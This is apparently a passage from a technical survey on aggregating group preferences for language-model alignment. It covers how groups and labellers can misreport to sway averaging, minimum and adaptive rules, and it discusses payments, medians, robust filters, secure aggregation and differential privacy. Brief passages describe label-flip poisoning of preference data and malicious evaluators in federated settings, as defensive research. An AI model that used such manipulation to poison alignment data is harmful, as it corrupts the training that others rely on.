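Under averaging, adding a constant to all of a group's scores has no effect, but a group gains by exaggerating the differences between its scores for different answers. If the 0.2 group in the running example scores answers as though its yes-share were 0, the model's yes-share $x$ falls from 0.633 to 0.567, and the group's true reward rises from 0.812 to 0.866.

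Limiting scores to the range from 0 to 1 doesn't prevent this. The group could return 1 for $x=0.2$ and 0 for everything else. The average score at 0.2 would then be 0.717, higher than anywhere else, so the best answer under the rule would be exactly the one the group wants. (PPO moves in small steps and might never find it, so in practice the group would need a less abrupt lie.)

Under the minimum rule, the group that reports the lowest scores decides the outcome, so a group can also gain influence by lowering all its scores by a constant. The 0.2 group can move $x$ from 0.55 to 0.2 by subtracting 0.49 from every score. Under the adaptive rule, with APPA's temperature of 0.1, a group that under-reports its scores by 0.1 eventually multiplies its weight relative to the others by about 2.7. The running history delays the effect, so the factor is about 1.6 after three rounds and 2.4 after ten.

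The table shows $x$ and, in brackets, the 0.2 group's true reward. The adaptive row leaves out APPA's switch to averaging.

| Rule | Honest scores | Every score lowered by 0.1 | Scores based on a false share of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.633 (0.812) | 0.633 (0.812) | 0.567 (0.866) |
| Adaptive weights | 0.567 (0.865) | 0.516 (0.900) | 0.464 (0.931) |
| Minimum | 0.550 (0.878) | 0.479 (0.922) | 0.450 (0.938) |

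With the switch, APPA gives the same result as the average rule, $x = 0.633$, when groups report honest scores. If the 0.2 group lowers its scores by 0.1, the reported Fairness Index drops to about 0.983, below the 0.99 threshold. This turns on the adaptive weights and moves $x$ to roughly 0.59.

If every group lowers its scores by the same amount, the effects cancel, and a group loses only if it stays honest while the others lower theirs. The effects of exaggeration don't cancel. Under averaging, three groups that exaggerate as far as they can will report shares of 1, 1 and 0, which puts $x$ at 0.667. The 0.2 group then gets 0.782, less than it would get if everyone were honest.

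*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that pooled comparisons also create incentives to misreport. In the earlier Borda example, the pooled reward model ranked B first, although 60% of people preferred A to both alternatives. If that 60% falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's average win rate drops from 70% to 40%, and A comes first with 60%.

### Charging groups for their influence

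Park and colleagues give an example of misreporting under the minimum form of their rule for pooling labellers' probabilities. One labeller gives an answer a probability of 0.6 and all the others give it 0.2. If everyone reports honestly, the pooled probability is one third. If the first labeller reports 13/15 instead, the pooled probability becomes exactly 0.6, the labeller's true value, however many other labellers there are.

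Their remedy adapts the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory, which charges each participant for the harm its report does to the others. Participant $i$ pays

$$c_i=\sum_{j\ne i}d(P_j,\hat P)\;-\;\min_{p}\sum_{j\ne i}d(P_j,p)$$

where $P_j$ is participant $j$'s reported opinion, $\hat P$ is the pooled opinion and $d$ measures distance. The first sum is how far the others are from the result. The second is how far they would have been if $i$ had taken no part. (The paper prints $P_i$ inside both sums, which must be a slip.)

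With squared distance, the pooled opinion is the plain mean, so the running example can show how the payment works for the 0.2 group.

| Reported share | $x$ | True distance | Payment | Distance plus payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (honest) | 0.633 | 0.188 | 0.094 | 0.282 |
| 0 | 0.567 | 0.134 | 0.161 | 0.295 |

The lie brings the model closer to the group but costs more than it gains. Park and colleagues prove that reporting honestly is a participant's best choice under this scheme, whatever the others report. With a suitable choice of $d$, the proof covers the whole family of pooling rules, including those that favour low scorers.

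The charges fall heavily on minorities. When all three groups are honest, the 0.9 group pays 0.036, the 0.8 group pays 0.014 and the 0.2 group pays 0.094, which is 65% of the total. The 0.2 group pays the most because its opinion is furthest from the others, and it is also the group that averaging serves worst.

Park and colleagues suggest that a government could collect the charge as a tax or a company could deduct it from labellers' pay. Both versions assume that people trade money against distance at a known rate, which seems doubtful when the participants are countries or religious groups. The proof also treats each question separately. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) argues that repeated rounds give workers more room to misreport for long-term influence, and that most payment schemes ignore this. APPA's running history creates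 an opportunity for this kind of misreporting.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes other payment schemes, which reward people according to how their answers compare with other people's and don't require a known right answer. The simplest of these pay for agreement, which would penalise people who honestly report a minority preference.

### What honesty costs without payments

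An algorithm is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor the average-maximising version of Zhong and colleagues' method is strategyproof. In their max-min example, one labeller gets 0.5 from answer A and 0.75 from answer B, while another gets 0.5 from A and 0.375 from B. The max-min rule picks A, but if the first labeller claims that A is worth nothing to them, it picks B.

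One dishonest labeller can do a lot of damage under averaging. In one example, a labeller pretends to care strongly about a feature of the answers that matters to nobody, and the server then picks an answer with that feature. The labeller gains almost nothing, but average welfare falls from near its maximum to near zero.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ labellers, any strategyproof algorithm achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average welfare in the worst case. They build on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. In the version for rules that use chance, a strategyproof rule must be a lottery over simple rules, each of which either depends on only one fixed voter or only ever chooses between two fixed options.

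Suppose ten labellers each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and 0 to everyone else, and all share a second choice worth 0.99 to each of them. Choosing that answer gives an average value of 0.99, but a rule that always selects one particular labeller's favourite gives an average of 0.1.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that following a randomly drawn participant is strategyproof under their assumptions, because nobody gains by misstating a choice that the model might copy. In their four datasets, this lottery fell 16% to 42% short of the best total welfare. They also show that a separate vote on each question is strategyproof. The vote counts only which answer a person prefers, so exaggerating the strength of a preference has no effect.

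Using the median also discourages lying. In the running example, the median yes-share is 0.8, and no group can move it closer to its own view by misreporting. But the mean reward drops from 0.904 under averaging to 0.877, and the 0.2 group's from 0.812 to 0.64.

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend this idea to reward models:

1. Fit a separate linear reward function to each labeller's comparisons.
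2. Work out a range of plausible values for each function's weights.
3. Take the median across labellers, one weight at a time.
4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable median within those ranges.

Errors in the fitted weights can still make lying pay, but only a little. The gain for labeller $i$ is at most a constant times

$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $n$ is the number of comparisons per labeller, $d$ is the number of features, and $\kappa_i$ is smaller when the labeller's comparisons cover more of what a policy might do. Four times as many comparisons halve the possible gain. The proof assumes that the policy can adjust each feature independently, which is unlikely for text. An answer can rarely become more detailed without also becoming longer.

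The method also guarantees that average welfare approaches its maximum as labellers and data increase. This relies on a lemma that the median approaches the mean as more labellers join, which can't hold for lopsided preferences. In the Pell Grant case, the mean effect of mentioning the grant is a gain of 1.2 points, but the median is a loss of 1, however many people take part. Using the median prevents a small group from swaying the result by exaggerating its stake, but it also ignores a small group whose stake really is large.

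### Trimming, medians and caps

Developers also must handle participants who want to damage the model or whose scoring software is broken. A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest reports before averaging. A median depends only on the middle of the ranked reports.

*Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) compared mean, median, trimmed-mean and adaptive rules in a network where several evaluators score a language model's output. When some evaluators misreported strategically, the average reward fell by 2.2% under both the plain mean and adaptive weighting, and by 0.8% under both the median and the trimmed mean. The adaptive rule trusts evaluators who agree with the consensus, which the dishonest evaluators helped to form. The result shows that adaptive weights can fail when participants control the signal that sets them, but it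 doesn't measure APPA's weakness, because APPA's weights favour low scorers rather than those who agree with the consensus.

There is less work on deliberate manipulation of stored comparisons. According to *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), earlier defences for this setting mostly deal with random labelling errors. The paper proposes versions of DPO that tolerate a limited number of deliberately reversed labels.

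All these defences limit the influence of extreme reports, including honest ones. In the earlier case of nine groups with a yes-share of 0.9 and a tenth group with 0.2, they would limit the tenth group's influence even if every group reported honestly.

| Rule | $x$ | Reward from the nine groups | Reward from the tenth group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, or mean without the highest and lowest share | 0.90 | 1.000 | 0.510 |
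| Average | 0.83 | 0.995 | 0.603 |
| Adaptive weights, capped at 0.2 per group | 0.76 | 0.980 | 0.686 |
| Adaptive weights, no cap | 0.66 | 0.942 | 0.788 |

Trimming removes the tenth group, so a cap on weight is a better compromise here. The cap lets the group count up to twice as much as it would under averaging, which still gives an honest minority some extra protection. If the group lies, no constant shift can push $x$ below 0.76, and falsely reporting a share of 0 lowers it only to 0.72.

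### When an honest minority looks like an attacker

The same problem occurs in general federated learning. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) describes research by Touat and colleagues in which standard robust methods filtered out honest clients because their data were statistically rare. Fairness weighting makes this worse. In q-FFL, clients with high losses send larger updates by design, and many filters flag large updates.

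In *FUSE*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to separate the two cases. Their server holds 20 correctly labelled examples of each class and computes the update each class would produce. It then tries to reconstruct every client's update as a weighted mixture of these class updates. It first rejects updates that need implausibly large weights, then those that no mixture fits well.

Each round of the FUSE tests included ten honest clients and four malicious ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, FUSE reached 73.9% accuracy under the most damaging attack, compared with 43.8% for the best rival method. Across the experiments, it rejected at most 9.7% of the updates from honest clients with high losses. Without an attack, it was up to 2.6 percentage points less accurate than the best rival.

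FUSE needs correctly labelled examples, but a contested survey question has no correct answer. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026), in *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential*, note that a community that genuinely distrusts medical institutions could send the same update as an attacker spreading misinformation. They suggest using a few trusted clients to define a safe range of updates, but acknowledge that this doesn't solve the underlying problem. Whoever picks the trusted clients also decides which opinions count as normal.

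Filters meant only to improve data quality can also change the outcome. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed annotators who gave highly inconsistent answers. This reversed the majority's judgement of whether content was harmful on 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistent answers may be noise, as the researchers argue, but developers should still check which groups lose members when they apply a filter.

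Some methods avoid part of the conflict. *FedTilt* (2025) uses one parameter to reduce the influence of outlying data and another to even out results between clients. It achieved both aims in a toy test with two simulated clients. This approach works when the outliers are stray points within a client's data, but it helps less when the whole client is the outlier. *Ditto* (2020) personalises models, so a group has less reason to lie because it can get a suitable model without changing everyone else's.

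Audits can catch some false reports without penalising unusual opinions. In the running example, a group's scores for different answers to the same question should all fit a single yes-share. If the 0.2 group lowers every score by 0.1, its score of 0.81 at $x=0.5$ implies a share of about 0.06 or 0.94, while its score of 0.90 at $x=0.2$ implies about 0.52. No single share fits both scores, which exposes the false report. A consistent lie, such as scoring everything from a false share of 0, passes this test. To detect it, the server needs reliable survey results for some of the questions. A discrepancy with those results is a reason to investigate but not proof of misreporting, since opinions change and small surveys are noisy.

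### What a score reveals

The arithmetic behind this audit also reveals a group's opinions, sometimes from a single score. In the running example, a reward of 0.96 for $x=0$ implies a yes-share of 0.2. That figure may already be public for a country, but for a clinic with ten patients it reveals that exactly two said yes. If one patient leaves and the share falls to 0.11, the server can infer that this patient said yes.

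Secure aggregation, mentioned earlier for model weights, can also hide individual scores. Each pair of groups agrees on a secret random number, which one group adds to its score and the other subtracts. At $x=0.5$, the three groups' true scores are 0.84, 0.91 and 0.91. With secret numbers of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.70 for the three pairs, they could send 1.49, 1.21 and −0.04, which add up to 2.66, the same total as the true scores. Real protocols use much larger random numbers, so that a masked score reveals nothing by itself, and include steps for groups that drop out.

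The average rule needs only this sum. The log-mean-exp rule with a fixed $\alpha$ can also use a sum, because each group can send $e^{\alpha r_i}$ and the server can take the logarithm of the total. The exact minimum requires the server to compare hidden values, which takes slower and more complex cryptography, but the log-mean-exp rule with a strongly negative $\alpha$ comes close to the minimum.

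APPA could use secure aggregation if the groups kept their own histories, although Srewa and colleagues don't propose this. Each group would compute $a_g=e^{-h_g/T}$ from its history $h_g$ and send masked versions of $a_g$ and $a_g r_{g,j}$. The server would then divide one sum by the other:

$$\frac{\sum_g a_g\,r_{g,j}}{\sum_g a_g}$$

This is the exact weighted average that APPA's formula approximates. The Fairness Index needs only the sum of the rewards and the sum of their squares. However, a group could claim any $a_g$, and the server would have no individual scores to audit or weights to cap.

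Sums can still reveal a group's score if the server scores the same answer twice and that group is missing the second time, because the score is the difference between the two sums. Jiang and colleagues also note that nobody has yet integrated secure aggregation with preference optimisation.

### Differential privacy and small groups

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from a result by adding random noise. A procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set of outcomes $S$,

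$$P(M(D)\in S)\le e^{\varepsilon}P(M(D')\in S)+\delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection. With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0$, changing one record can make any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely.

A privacy guarantee can cover one comparison or everything one person contributed. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) finds that randomised response, a classic method that flips some labels at random, performs acceptably in the first case but poorly in the second. With $\varepsilon=1$, it keeps 73% of labels unchanged. If one person supplied 100 labels and all of them together must satisfy $\varepsilon=1$, the simplest accounting allows $\varepsilon=0.01$ per label. The method then keeps only 50.25% of labels unchanged, barely better than chance. The paper proposes an algorithm with lower error for user-level privacy.

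Small groups need more noise because each member has a larger effect on the group's share. The table uses Laplace noise, a standard choice, with $\varepsilon=1$ for a single yes/no question. The last column assumes fresh noise on every question. This noise lowers a group's average reward, which raises its adaptive weight.

| Members | Standard deviation of the noise in the yes-share | Increase in adaptive weight at $T=0.1$ |
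|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.141 | 22% |
| 20 | 0.071 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | almost none |

If the 0.2 group had 20 members, this noise would typically move $x$ by about 0.024 under averaging and 0.035 under the minimum rule. With ten members and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the group's adaptive weight would more than double, so the server would give the most weight to one of its least accurate signals. A group can limit these effects by adding noise to its share once per question and computing all its scores from that noisy share, which causes no further privacy loss.

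Averaging also works well with secure aggregation. Each group can add a little noise, so that only the total carries the full amount. For ten groups of ten people, this reduces the typical error in the mean share from 0.045, when every group adds the full amount, to 0.014.

When clients send model updates, they usually limit the size of each gradient and add noise to it. Jiang and colleagues argue that this hurts DPO more than ordinary fine-tuning, because DPO learns from the difference between the gradients for the preferred and rejected answers, and noise can easily swamp that difference early in training. They conjecture that the number of comparisons each client needs grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the privacy parameter. Halving $\varepsilon$ would then require four times as much data, which a small group may not have.

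Results for centralised training are more encouraging. *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 15% better alignment than earlier private methods for $\varepsilon$ between 2 and 5. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) claims performance comparable to ordinary DPO, but it protects only individual records and leaves protecting whole users to future work.
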